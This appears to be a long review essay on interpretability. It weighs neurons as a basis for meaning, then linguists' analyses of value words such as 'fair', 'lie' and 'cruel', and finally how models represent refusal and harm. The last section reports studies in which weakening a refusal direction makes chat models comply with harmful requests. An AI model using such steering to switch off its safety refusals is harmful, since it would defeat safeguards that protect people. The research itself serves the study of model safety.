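Neurons are also better candidates for the right axes than arbitrary directions are. Rotating a space leaves distances unchanged, but rotating the neurons changes what the layer computes, because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately. With ReLU, for example, (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If the point is first rotated by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Axes with this special status form a privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons but does not guarantee it.

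### Why the field left neurons

The most famous evidence against using neurons as a basis came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, where one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In their one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Superposition seemed to explain these results, and sparse autoencoders seemed to solve the problem.

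Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two further reasons: representations appeared to change from one layer to the next, and facts appeared to be spread over many neurons.

### A few hundred neurons for one task

Part of the case against neurons came from measuring in the wrong place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units one needs to account for a single behaviour, the agreement of verbs with their subjects. After "The parents", for instance, a model should prefer "are" to "is". The team ranked units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, fixed all the others at their average values, and calculated

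$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{kept}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

where *m* is the strength of the preference for the correct verb. If it is 5 in the full model, 1 with every unit fixed and 4.6 with the chosen units running, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and a circuit of dictionary features needs about as many units. Earlier comparisons used the layer's output, after the model has added the neurons' vectors together. A circuit built from that output needs about 100 times as many units. A more accurate way of estimating influence removed the remaining difference between neurons and dictionary features.

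The team also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from 257 influential ones and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Adjusting a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

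These interventions are good evidence that the neurons do something specific in this task. But the team chose the 23 for their clear descriptions. And although the task needs few neurons, each could still have several meanings, because the same 200 could take part in dozens of unrelated tasks.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have a single job. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at the company Goodfire, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

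Cammarata attributes the offshoots to how neurons grow during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the model had packed two unrelated patterns together. The neuron for cats and cars may have a similarly ordinary explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape they share.

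This explains why two patterns share a neuron, but it doesn't make them one concept, because a series of sensible steps can connect very different things. For example, "candidate" comes from a Latin word for someone dressed in white, because Roman office-seekers wore white togas, but a definition of the English word wouldn't mention white.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as "one thing", such as whether related idioms in two languages are one job or two. He doesn't think much in interpretability depends on this, but it matters a great deal for a basis of meaning. NSM linguists face the same difficulty when they count the meanings of a verb. *Media Monitor* also reports scepticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who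 estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, offers a more systematic way to count. It examines which other neurons make a given neuron fire and which ones use its output, then groups the neuron's firings into "modes" with similar connections. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode or one dominant mode, though the team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. However, a mode is a role in the computation, and the team treats the similarity of the texts that activate a neuron as a secondary question. A neuron with one mode therefore has one function but may not have one meaning.

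The team had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A model that read the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since "American places" would probably separate texts about Colorado from random ones too.
- A model used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. Putting these predictions in place of a silenced neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The result covers only strong firing.
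- Agents used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A description that merely summarised known examples would be unlikely to achieve this.

All three results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreak attempts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. An unsuspected second function would be most likely to appear on strange inputs like these.

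Other evidence suggests that even a neuron with one main function has parts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use a neuron's weights to score every token in the model's vocabulary. If a few tokens stand out sharply, the weights probably encode a single concept. Their program rotates the weight vector to make a few tokens stand out more, with a penalty for moving far from the original. It then hides those tokens and repeats the search, 50 times per vector. The researchers call the resulting directions vocabulary channels.

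Removing one channel from a neuron's weights weakened its response to the matching texts and largely preserved its other responses. The descriptions of the channels were less reliable. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed a test in which texts written to fit the description had to activate the neuron more than other texts did. About 20% of random directions passed the same test.

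Avrahamy and colleagues consider most neurons polysemantic, but their results don't directly contradict Cammarata's estimate, because the program searches for 50 channels regardless of how many concepts the neuron represents. Many of those channels could be closely related variants of one function. But a neuron isn't atomic if researchers can remove its responses one at a time.

### One word for two Johns

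Shone and Dunlap, fellowship researchers at Anthropic, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the activation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

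One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John", and a reader of those texts could easily conclude that it mixes computer security with the Bible. The neuron looks much simpler when judged by its output, because it promotes "John" in both contexts.

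But the two cases share only a word. Explications of the program and the evangelist would have almost no lines in common. One could reply that the name "John" is itself a concept, and that a model that predicts text certainly needs to represent it. French text would be a good test, because in French the evangelist is Jean but the program is still John the Ripper. If the neuron promotes "John" only for the program, it represents an English word. If it promotes "Jean" for the evangelist, it represents something more abstract, though still a name and not a person.

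The "John" neuron is close to the model's final layer, where one would expect units for particular words. Earlier layers may have more neurons for meanings. But the 1% figure counts the "John" neuron as a success, so it measures how readable the outputs are, not how many of them are units of meaning. Readable outputs can be useful whether or not they are units of meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses them to detect harmful text.

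### Larger models use more neurons

Even if people can interpret each neuron, a token may involve too many of them to follow. Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs at a time. They used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few small groups of neurons called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

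A study published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, asked whether this holds for other models. It took the same 2.9% as the limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply, as it did in the other families without experts:

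| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. Karne's dictionaries for the same model had 10 to 20 active features at a time. The comparison is rough because those dictionaries didn't have to stay within the same limit on loss. Still, it suggests that neurons are sparse for one narrow task but much less sparse for everything a model does with a token.

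The original 2.9% result also left out one expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering program sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. We don't know whether the same is true of Goodfire's model, and the study hasn't yet tested the 90% estimate.

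Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives two theoretical reasons to expect less superposition in neurons than in the activations that pass between layers: superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the activations need compression much more than the neurons do. If she is right, neurons could be a good basis for what the feed-forward layers compute. They would still be an incomplete basis for the whole model, because attention layers also add to the activations and have no neurons of this kind.

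### Do the same neurons appear in other models?

The neurons of a model are fixed, but another training run could produce different ones. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this with five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated best with it. They then subtracted from that correlation the best one they got with random mixtures of the other model's neurons, and called the difference the excess correlation. If the best match is 0.8 and the best mixture reaches 0.2, the excess is 0.6. If the mixture reaches 0.7, the excess is only 0.1, which means the other model's neurons match hardly better than arbitrary directions.

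Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its average excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia 160M but higher in GPT-2 Small, at 4.16%. Most of these neurons were easy to interpret, but few looked like elements of meaning. Some responded to words starting with a particular letter, some to a comma just before the current token, and others to the position in the text, though one responded to medical writing. The models being compared shared an architecture and training data, which should have made matches as likely as possible.

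In a newer test with similar results, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that the share of universal neurons in five GPT-2 Small models rose from 4.74% to 5.71% during training. The final share was 11.33% with a lower threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a higher one of 0.6. Silencing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than silencing all the others, which reportedly had little effect. This surprising result needs replication, since it would mean that GPT-2 can work without about 94% of its neurons. If it holds up, the neurons that recur across models are also the ones that matter most, much like the stable features in dictionaries.

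When the architecture changes as well, neurons match far less well than learned features, as in the comparison of Pythia with Mamba. Matching neurons one to one may be too strict, because two models could split the same computation among their neurons differently. The six groups of neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the Dallas question match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues found using learned features in Claude, a different model. However, Arora and colleagues already knew those categories when they sorted the neurons into groups.

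GPT-2 and Pythia also use an older kind of neuron without a gate, so neurons in recent models might recur more often. The high share of legible neurons in those recent models isn't evidence of this, since every neuron in two models could have one clear function without the models sharing any of those functions. Cammarata's own experiments give a reason to expect neurons to differ between models. When he trained versions of InceptionV1 that varied 300-fold in size, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Using neurons removes the need to choose a dictionary size, but the size of the model still affects how specific the neurons are.

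## Do value words break down into shared primitives?

Value words such as "fair", "lie" and "cruel" usually express a judgement as well as a description, unlike a feature for Colorado or for commas. People from different cultures also often disagree about how to apply these words, which makes them a hard test for any list of basic meanings. NSM has two primes for value, GOOD and BAD, and its linguists try to define every other value word using these two and the other primes.

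### Good, bad, right and wrong

Some moral philosophers have also held that "good" has no definition. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore considered definitions such as "pleasant" and pointed out that people can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good. If the two words meant the same thing, the question would be as pointless as asking whether something pleasant is pleasant. His argument resembles the linguists' argument from failed paraphrases of GOOD and has a similar weakness. A definition can be correct without being obvious, so the question may seem open only because nobody has thought it through.

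Wierzbicka points out in *English* (2006) that even if GOOD is a prime, its meaning doesn't determine which things are good. Two peoples could share GOOD and BAD and still disagree about the value of almost everything. The claim is only that every language has words for making such judgements.

Wierzbicka denies that "right" and "wrong" are universal in this way, and says they have no equivalents in her native Polish. English speakers use "right" both for a moral choice and for a correct answer. According to NSM Approach, "right" came to mean "correct" under the influence of the Reformation. Speakers of a language without such words can still condemn a theft as bad, but calling it "wrong" also likens it to a mistake in arithmetic.

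### Is "fair" an English idea?

"Fair" is a more disputed example. Wierzbicka argues that no other language has an equivalent, except where speakers have borrowed the English word. Germans have borrowed it, and her daughters, who grew up in Australia speaking Polish and English, used to complain to her in Polish, "to nie fair". The nearest French word, *juste*, covers more. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children for examples of what is not *juste*, they mentioned lying, stealing and breaking things, along with cheating at games and sharing a cake unequally. The English translation of his book uses "fair", although an English-speaking child wouldn't normally call breaking a cup unfair.

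"Fair" doesn't simply mean "equal" either. The father of an only child can be strict but fair, though he has no other child to treat equally. Wierzbicka argues that a trader in a Moroccan market who quotes each customer a different price isn't being unfair, because the price there isn't supposed to be the same for everyone.

In her analysis, fairness concerns people who do things together and accept common rules. The explication of "that's not fair" begins with the judgement that someone did something bad and that other people would say the same. It then adds that when people want to do things with others, they know that they can't do certain kinds of things, because these would be bad for the others. The person did something of this kind, so others can object, "you can't do things like this". If the analysis is correct, "fair" is a local word built from shared parts, including BAD, WANT,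 KNOW and CAN.

The explication doesn't list the acts that break the rules, and Wierzbicka considers such a list impossible. The explication may still be too broad. Murdering a business partner seems to fit every line, yet "unfair" is a strange word for murder. Nothing in the explication makes the word weak, so it doesn't support the reply that murder is unfair and "unfair" is merely too weak a word for it.

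In Language Log's *No word for fair?*, the linguist Mark Liberman questions Wierzbicka's history of the word "fair". She dates its modern sense to the eighteenth century or later. She traces the phrase "fair play" to the end of the sixteenth century but discounts it because its opposite was "foul play" rather than "unfair play". Liberman found "fair play" about a hundred years earlier in the work of the poets Robert Henryson and John Skelton, who already used it for conduct outside games.

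Readers of his post offered equivalents from other languages. A Slovene speaker proposed *pošten*, which is distinct from the Slovene word for "just", though he added that Slovene children also shout "to ni fer!" Two Swedish speakers disagreed about *rättvis*. One considered it an exact match, while the other pointed out that the related noun means "justice", which makes the philosopher John Rawls's phrase "justice as fairness" very hard to translate. These are individual speakers' impressions, but one good equivalent would refute the claim that there are none.

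Other critics appeal to behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people in many countries refuse low ones. The economist Bart Wilson, who had taken up Wierzbicka's claim, replied that average offers range from 26% to 48% of the money in different cultures. However, he also reported a range of 28% to 44% within the United States when experimenters changed the procedure, so the differences between cultures may have nothing to do with language. Liberman knew of no evidence that having a word for "fair" affects how people play.

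Wierzbicka could accept all of this, because people can resent a bad offer without thinking about common rules. She quotes a story in which an Aboriginal woman in Australia, whose daughter has been ill, asks her friend, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. The friend refuses because everybody has to shop in the morning, but gives the woman some bread of her own. The woman feels that her friend is not being a good "sister". The friend is thinking of a rule that applies to everyone, and the woman is thinking of an obligation between kin. They could express both thoughts with GOOD and BAD, but only the friend's is about fairness in Wierzbicka's sense.

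### What counts as a lie?

"Lie" has a much shorter explication than "fair". The one in Wierzbicka's *‘Prototypes save’* (1990) has four lines, where X is the speaker and Y is the person addressed.

1. "X said something to Y." A person who deceives others by wearing a disguise is therefore not lying.
2. "X knew it was not true." This rules out honest mistakes.
3. "X said it because X wanted Y to think it was true." Jokes and irony fail this condition.
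4. "People would say: if someone does this, it is bad." This line adds the evaluation.

Wierzbicka wrote it in response to an experiment by Coleman and Kay (1981). In *Prototype semantics*, they proposed that a typical lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these elements, and asked people whether the character had lied. The stories below follow the version in *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020), which was adapted for Indonesian readers, for example by replacing golf with chess.

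| Story | False | Speaker disbelieves it | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man who has eaten a cake denies it | yes | yes | yes |
| A guest praises a dull party to be polite and doesn't expect his hostess to believe him | yes | yes | no |
| A girl pretends to be ill to avoid a test, then finds that she really is ill | no | yes | yes |
| A boy on his way to play video games says he is going past a shop, not knowing that it has moved | yes | no | yes |
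| A football fan with a ticket for that day's match calls in sick, and really is sick | no | yes | no |
| A woman who has just met her ex-boyfriend is asked about him and says, truthfully, that he has been ill | no | no | yes |
| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | yes | no | no |
| A chess player truthfully says that someone else moved a piece | no | no | no |

The labels for the football fan are questionable, since he presumably wants his boss to believe him. Respondents said that the character had lied, that the character had not lied, or that they couldn't tell. They also rated how sure they were that others would agree, and the two answers together gave a score on a seven-point scale.

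The cake story had by far the highest score and the chess story by far the lowest. Coleman and Kay then compared the 19 pairs in which one story has all the elements of the other and at least one more. In every pair, most people gave the story with more elements the higher score. The speaker's disbelief mattered most, followed by the intent to deceive and then actual falsity.

Coleman and Kay concluded from this pattern that the meaning of "lie" is a prototype, which an act can match to a greater or lesser degree. A definition with fixed components doesn't predict the pattern, because if a lie must have all three elements, a story with two is no more a lie than a story with none.

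The scores alone don't prove that conclusion. If half the respondents gave a story 7 and the other half gave it 1, the average would be 4, even though nobody considered it half a lie. In 1983, the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman showed that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though every odd number fits the definition equally well. Graded ratings can therefore coexist with a strict definition.

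Wierzbicka responded by keeping the definition and excluding some of the borderline cases. She argued that a polite remark such as "What a lovely party!" isn't really a lie, because lying is bad and such remarks generally aren't. Goddard considers her explication fully compatible with the graded responses. They may be compatible if people give higher scores to stories that match more lines of the explication, but then people are using it much as Coleman and Kay say they use a prototype.

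Applied strictly, the explication makes only the cake story a lie. The girl who pretended to be ill didn't know that her statement was untrue, because it was true. Yet Coleman and Kay's respondents gave more weight to whether the speaker disbelieved the statement than to whether it was false. Replacing KNOW with THINK, which is also a prime, would solve this problem. It would also bring the explication closer to the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls the most widely accepted, which doesn't require the statement to be false. But Turri and Turri concluded in a 2015 study, which Adha cites, that the ordinary meaning does require falsity, so that someone like the girl only thinks she is lying.

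Sweetser (2012), in *The definition of lie*, explains the unclear cases with a cultural model of how people exchange information. In the simplest version, people know what they are talking about and speak to inform each other, so every false statement is a deception. Judgements become uncertain where the model doesn't hold, for instance at a party, where people often speak just to be polite.

The line with BAD is also in dispute. Peeters (2018), in *(White) lies and (pieux) mensonges*, wants to remove it, because one can say without contradiction, "John lied to Mary, and I think he did the right thing." The example doesn't quite refute the line, because the line is about what people would say, and the speaker may disagree with them. But Wierzbicka's own 2006 explication omits the line. Peeters puts the disapproval in a cultural script, a separate statement about what people in a particular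 culture consider good or bad. On that account, "lie" is a purely descriptive word for something that many people condemn.

Speakers of other languages give the elements of a lie different weights. In *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, Adha (2023) found that the 102 Indonesians and the Chinese speakers cared more about whether the statement was false than about what the speaker believed. Hungarians and Russians, like English speakers, gave belief the most weight. All four groups in the study considered white lies acceptable, which supports Peeters.

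These differences may come from the words rather than from people's views about lying. An Indonesian dictionary defines *bohong*, the word in Adha's questionnaire, as not matching the facts, so the respondents may have been using it correctly. In Bislama, a Pacific creole, the closest verb to "lie" is *giaman*, which refers to something common and sometimes necessary. NSM linguists can describe such differences by changing a few lines of an explication, so the words can share parts without sharing a concept of lying.

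### Does "cruel" have a descriptive core?

Philosophers call concepts like cruelty and courage "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Bernard Williams popularized the term in 1985. "Good" and "bad" are thin because they evaluate but describe little. Separabilists think a thick concept consists of a description and an evaluation that can be separated. On the simplest version of this view, "cruel" means roughly "causing suffering on purpose, which is bad".

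John McDowell challenged this view in a 1981 essay, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. If the description were separate from the evaluation, someone who didn't share or even understand the evaluation could learn the description and apply it correctly to new cases. McDowell saw no reason to assume this is always possible. Cruel acts may have nothing in common except that they deserve a certain kind of condemnation, so an outsider might be unable to group them together. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness, because the acts form no recognisable shape when described in neutral terms.

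Trying to define "X was cruel to Y" in primes shows what he had in mind. A first attempt might be that X did something to Y, Y felt something very bad because of it, and X knew this would happen. But a dentist can fit that description. Adding that X didn't do it for Y's good excludes the dentist, but not a judge who sends a dangerous man to prison. The definition is also too narrow, because a man who never considers what his dog feels can be cruel to it without knowing that it suffers. We could keep adding exceptions, but the dentist and the judge don't seem cruel because the suffering they cause is justified, and calling it justified is already an evaluation.

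Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell in the same volume by comparing moral judgement with humour. Funny things probably have no neutral description in common either, but we can still distinguish a joke from the amusement it causes. The comparison shows that we can separate a reaction from the things that cause it even when those things are shapeless, but a definition of "cruel" would also need a neutral description of what cruel acts share, which the comparison doesn't supply.

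In a 2000 essay, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that if moral terms had no descriptive pattern at all, it would be hard to explain how anyone learns them. People learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, so the examples must have a pattern in common. A follower of McDowell can answer that learners do pick up a pattern, but that only people who care about suffering in the right way can see it.

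In 2009, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise in which a thick concept might specify only the general kind of feature that matters and leave the rest to evaluation. "Cruel" would then mean something like "bad because of some feature to do with making others suffer". The concept would still break down into simpler parts, but removing the evaluation would leave a description too vague to identify cruel acts.

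Pekka Väyrynen went further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that the evaluation usually isn't part of a thick word's meaning and that people infer it from how others use the word. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexually explicit jokes may refuse to call them lewd but still understand the word. Peeters similarly moves the disapproval out of the definition of "lie".

These views predict different explications. If simple separabilism is correct, linguists should be able to delete the line with BAD and still identify the same acts from the remaining lines. If Väyrynen is right, many explications need no such line. On Elstein and Hurka's view, BECAUSE should connect BAD to the rest, so deleting BAD would make the explication useless. If McDowell is right, the list of exceptions would probably either never end or keep reintroducing the evaluation.

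"Lie" fits the first two views fairly well, because the other three lines of its explication identify most clear cases without BAD. "Fair" fits Elstein and Hurka's view better, because its explication refers to acts that people can't do because they would be bad for others, but doesn't specify those acts. Even the first attempt at a neutral description of "cruel" used BAD, in the statement that Y "felt something very bad". A separabilist can correctly answer that a bad feeling isn't the same as a bad act, so finding BAD somewhere in an explication doesn't settle the dispute.

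### What ratings and shared words reveal

Other researchers have looked for common elements of value without defining any words. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood used a method called the semantic differential, in which people rate words on seven-point scales between opposites, such as good and bad, strong and weak, or fast and slow. Many of the scales were related. For example, words that people rate as good also tend to be rated as pleasant, so a single dimension can stand for both scales. Osgood found that three dimensions accounted for much of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

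He and his colleagues later repeated the work in more than twenty language communities. They built the scales from adjectives that local teenagers supplied, because translated American adjectives might have imposed an American pattern. The same three dimensions recurred, and evaluation was generally the most important.

This is good evidence for a shared contrast between positive and negative, but it reveals little about definitions. "Murder" and "plague" could have almost the same three scores despite their different meanings. The method also can't determine whether GOOD and BAD are two separate meanings, as NSM linguists believe, or two ends of one, because the scales present them as opposites. A recurring dimension needn't correspond to a prime, since neither STRONG nor ACTIVE is on the linguists' list.

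In 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published a study in *Science* of emotion words in 2,474 languages. Like Youn and colleagues, they used colexification to measure how close meanings are. They compared the resulting networks of 24 emotion concepts across 20 language families.

The networks differed considerably. In the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, anxiety was closely linked to fear, while in the Austroasiatic languages it was linked more to grief and regret. Geographically closer families had more similar networks, which suggests that neighbours influence each other's vocabulary or share some history. But all the families distinguished emotions mainly by whether they are pleasant or unpleasant and by how much they arouse the body. These two dimensions roughly match Osgood's evaluation and activity.

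The researchers chose the 24 concepts in advance, so the study could miss emotions for which English has no word. A shared word shows that two meanings are related, but not what either consists of. Even so, the contrast between positive and negative appears both in how people rate words and in which meanings share a word. This evidence for a shared dimension from good to bad is much stronger than the evidence that any two languages share a full definition of "fair", "lie" or "cruel". Linguists have revised their definition of "lie" several times for English alone, and its nearest equivalents in other languages apply under different conditions.

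## Do models build safety-relevant concepts from shared parts?

People disagree about how to define "lie" and "cruel", but researchers can look for whatever represents such concepts inside a language model. The usual method is to collect two sets of texts that differ in the concept, record the model's activations for each, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

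Researchers check that the direction *v* matters by steering, which means adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is writing and seeing how the output changes. The subtraction always yields a direction, because any two sets of texts differ somehow. The direction may be a simple unit, a mixture of several, or something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

### Kinds of refusal

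The most studied example is refusal, where a chatbot declines a request. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and found a single direction in each model that largely controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the models decline even harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones.

Chatbots also refuse requests for other reasons, such as when they lack an ability or a question is too vague. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to inability or vagueness formed another.

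A cosine of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared part than it looks, because the team drew the harmless prompts for ten of the 11 directions from the same pool. If the average activations for dangerous, vague and harmless requests were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions from the harmless corner would then meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though dangerous and vague requests would be no more similar to each other than either is to harmless requests.

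The model's behaviour is better evidence. Steering along any of the 11 directions increased refusals by about the same amount, including refusals of harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing details. A feature dictionary showed a similar pattern, in which a core of features was active in many kinds of refusal and others were specific to a few. Interfering with the safety direction mostly affected safety refusals and left many of the others in place. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar division in the same model between refusing harmful requests and refusing requests about the model itself. The directions for these two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart, and each mainly affected its own kind.

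*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks one refusal direction down further. The direction's main learned features were for hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, "please", the first person, apologies and the standard opening words of a refusal. These all describe how a refusal sounds, and none is about harm. In this small model, only the feature for the opening words carried the direction's causal effect. Most of the features were just correlates, including the hedging feature, which was the best at distinguishing refusals from wrong answers.

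### Cones and independence

An average may also miss directions that would work just as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by numerical optimisation instead. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ for which every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

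controls refusal. These combinations fill a cone. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested, although the effect became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

A five-dimensional cone doesn't necessarily mean that refusal has five parts, because different directions in the cone could trigger the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that work independently. Perpendicular directions often failed this test, because interfering with one changed how strongly the other was present in later layers. When they added a penalty for such side effects, they still found several directions that influenced refusal, and in the one model where they combined them, the effects added up.

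This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but the team optimised all the directions for the same target responses and did not identify a meaning for each. Interfering with the original averaged direction also lowered scores, as a side effect, on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Using the optimised directions instead reduced this loss by about 40% on average. The averaged direction had apparently mixed refusal with something else.

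### Harm without refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a direction computed from those requests could represent either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by token position. At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, after the fixed text that chat software adds to every request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model accepted was therefore in the harmful cluster at the first position and in the accepted cluster at the second.

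Steering along either direction produces refusals, so the team needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is convincing, but the second is ambiguous, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of the work. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. If the refusal direction simply promotes such words, the model would answer "No" whether or not it represented the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction does seem to work at this shallow level. A better test would use neutral answers such as "A" and "B".

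The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) finds in five model families that the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

Harm itself may have parts. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired harmful requests with similar harmless ones, such as code for a virus that deletes files and code for a tool that backs them up. They computed a harm direction $v_c$ for each of 11 categories and a general direction $v_g$ for all of them together. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

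$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Here $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. If $\hat{v}_g$ is (1, 0) and $v_c$ is (0.8, 0.6), the remainder $r_c$ is (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the general-harm direction.

Adding several of these remainders to harmless requests changed how often the models classified the requests as potentially harmful, which should not happen if harm is a single unit. The remainders for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effect in all three models. Those for malware and fraud had little or no effect. The order of the categories was almost the same in every model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

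Some of this may reflect subject rather than harm. The harmless counterpart of a pornographic screenplay was a romantic drama, so the remainder for adult content probably includes sex as a topic. If the remainder makes a harmless request look like a request for pornography, the model is classifying a different request, and the remainder isn't a second component of harm.

The results from Qwen 2.5 7B also support the distinction between harm and refusal, and they don't depend on the ambiguous "No". The remainder for hate and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1% of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time.

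Most of the remainders also increased the activations' similarity to general harm in later layers more than random perpendicular directions did. This can happen because each layer mixes the numbers it receives. If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, (0, 0.6) becomes (0.3, 0.6), and the remainder now has a component along general harm. Directions that are perpendicular in one layer can therefore contribute to the same concept in the next.

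### Refusal in other languages

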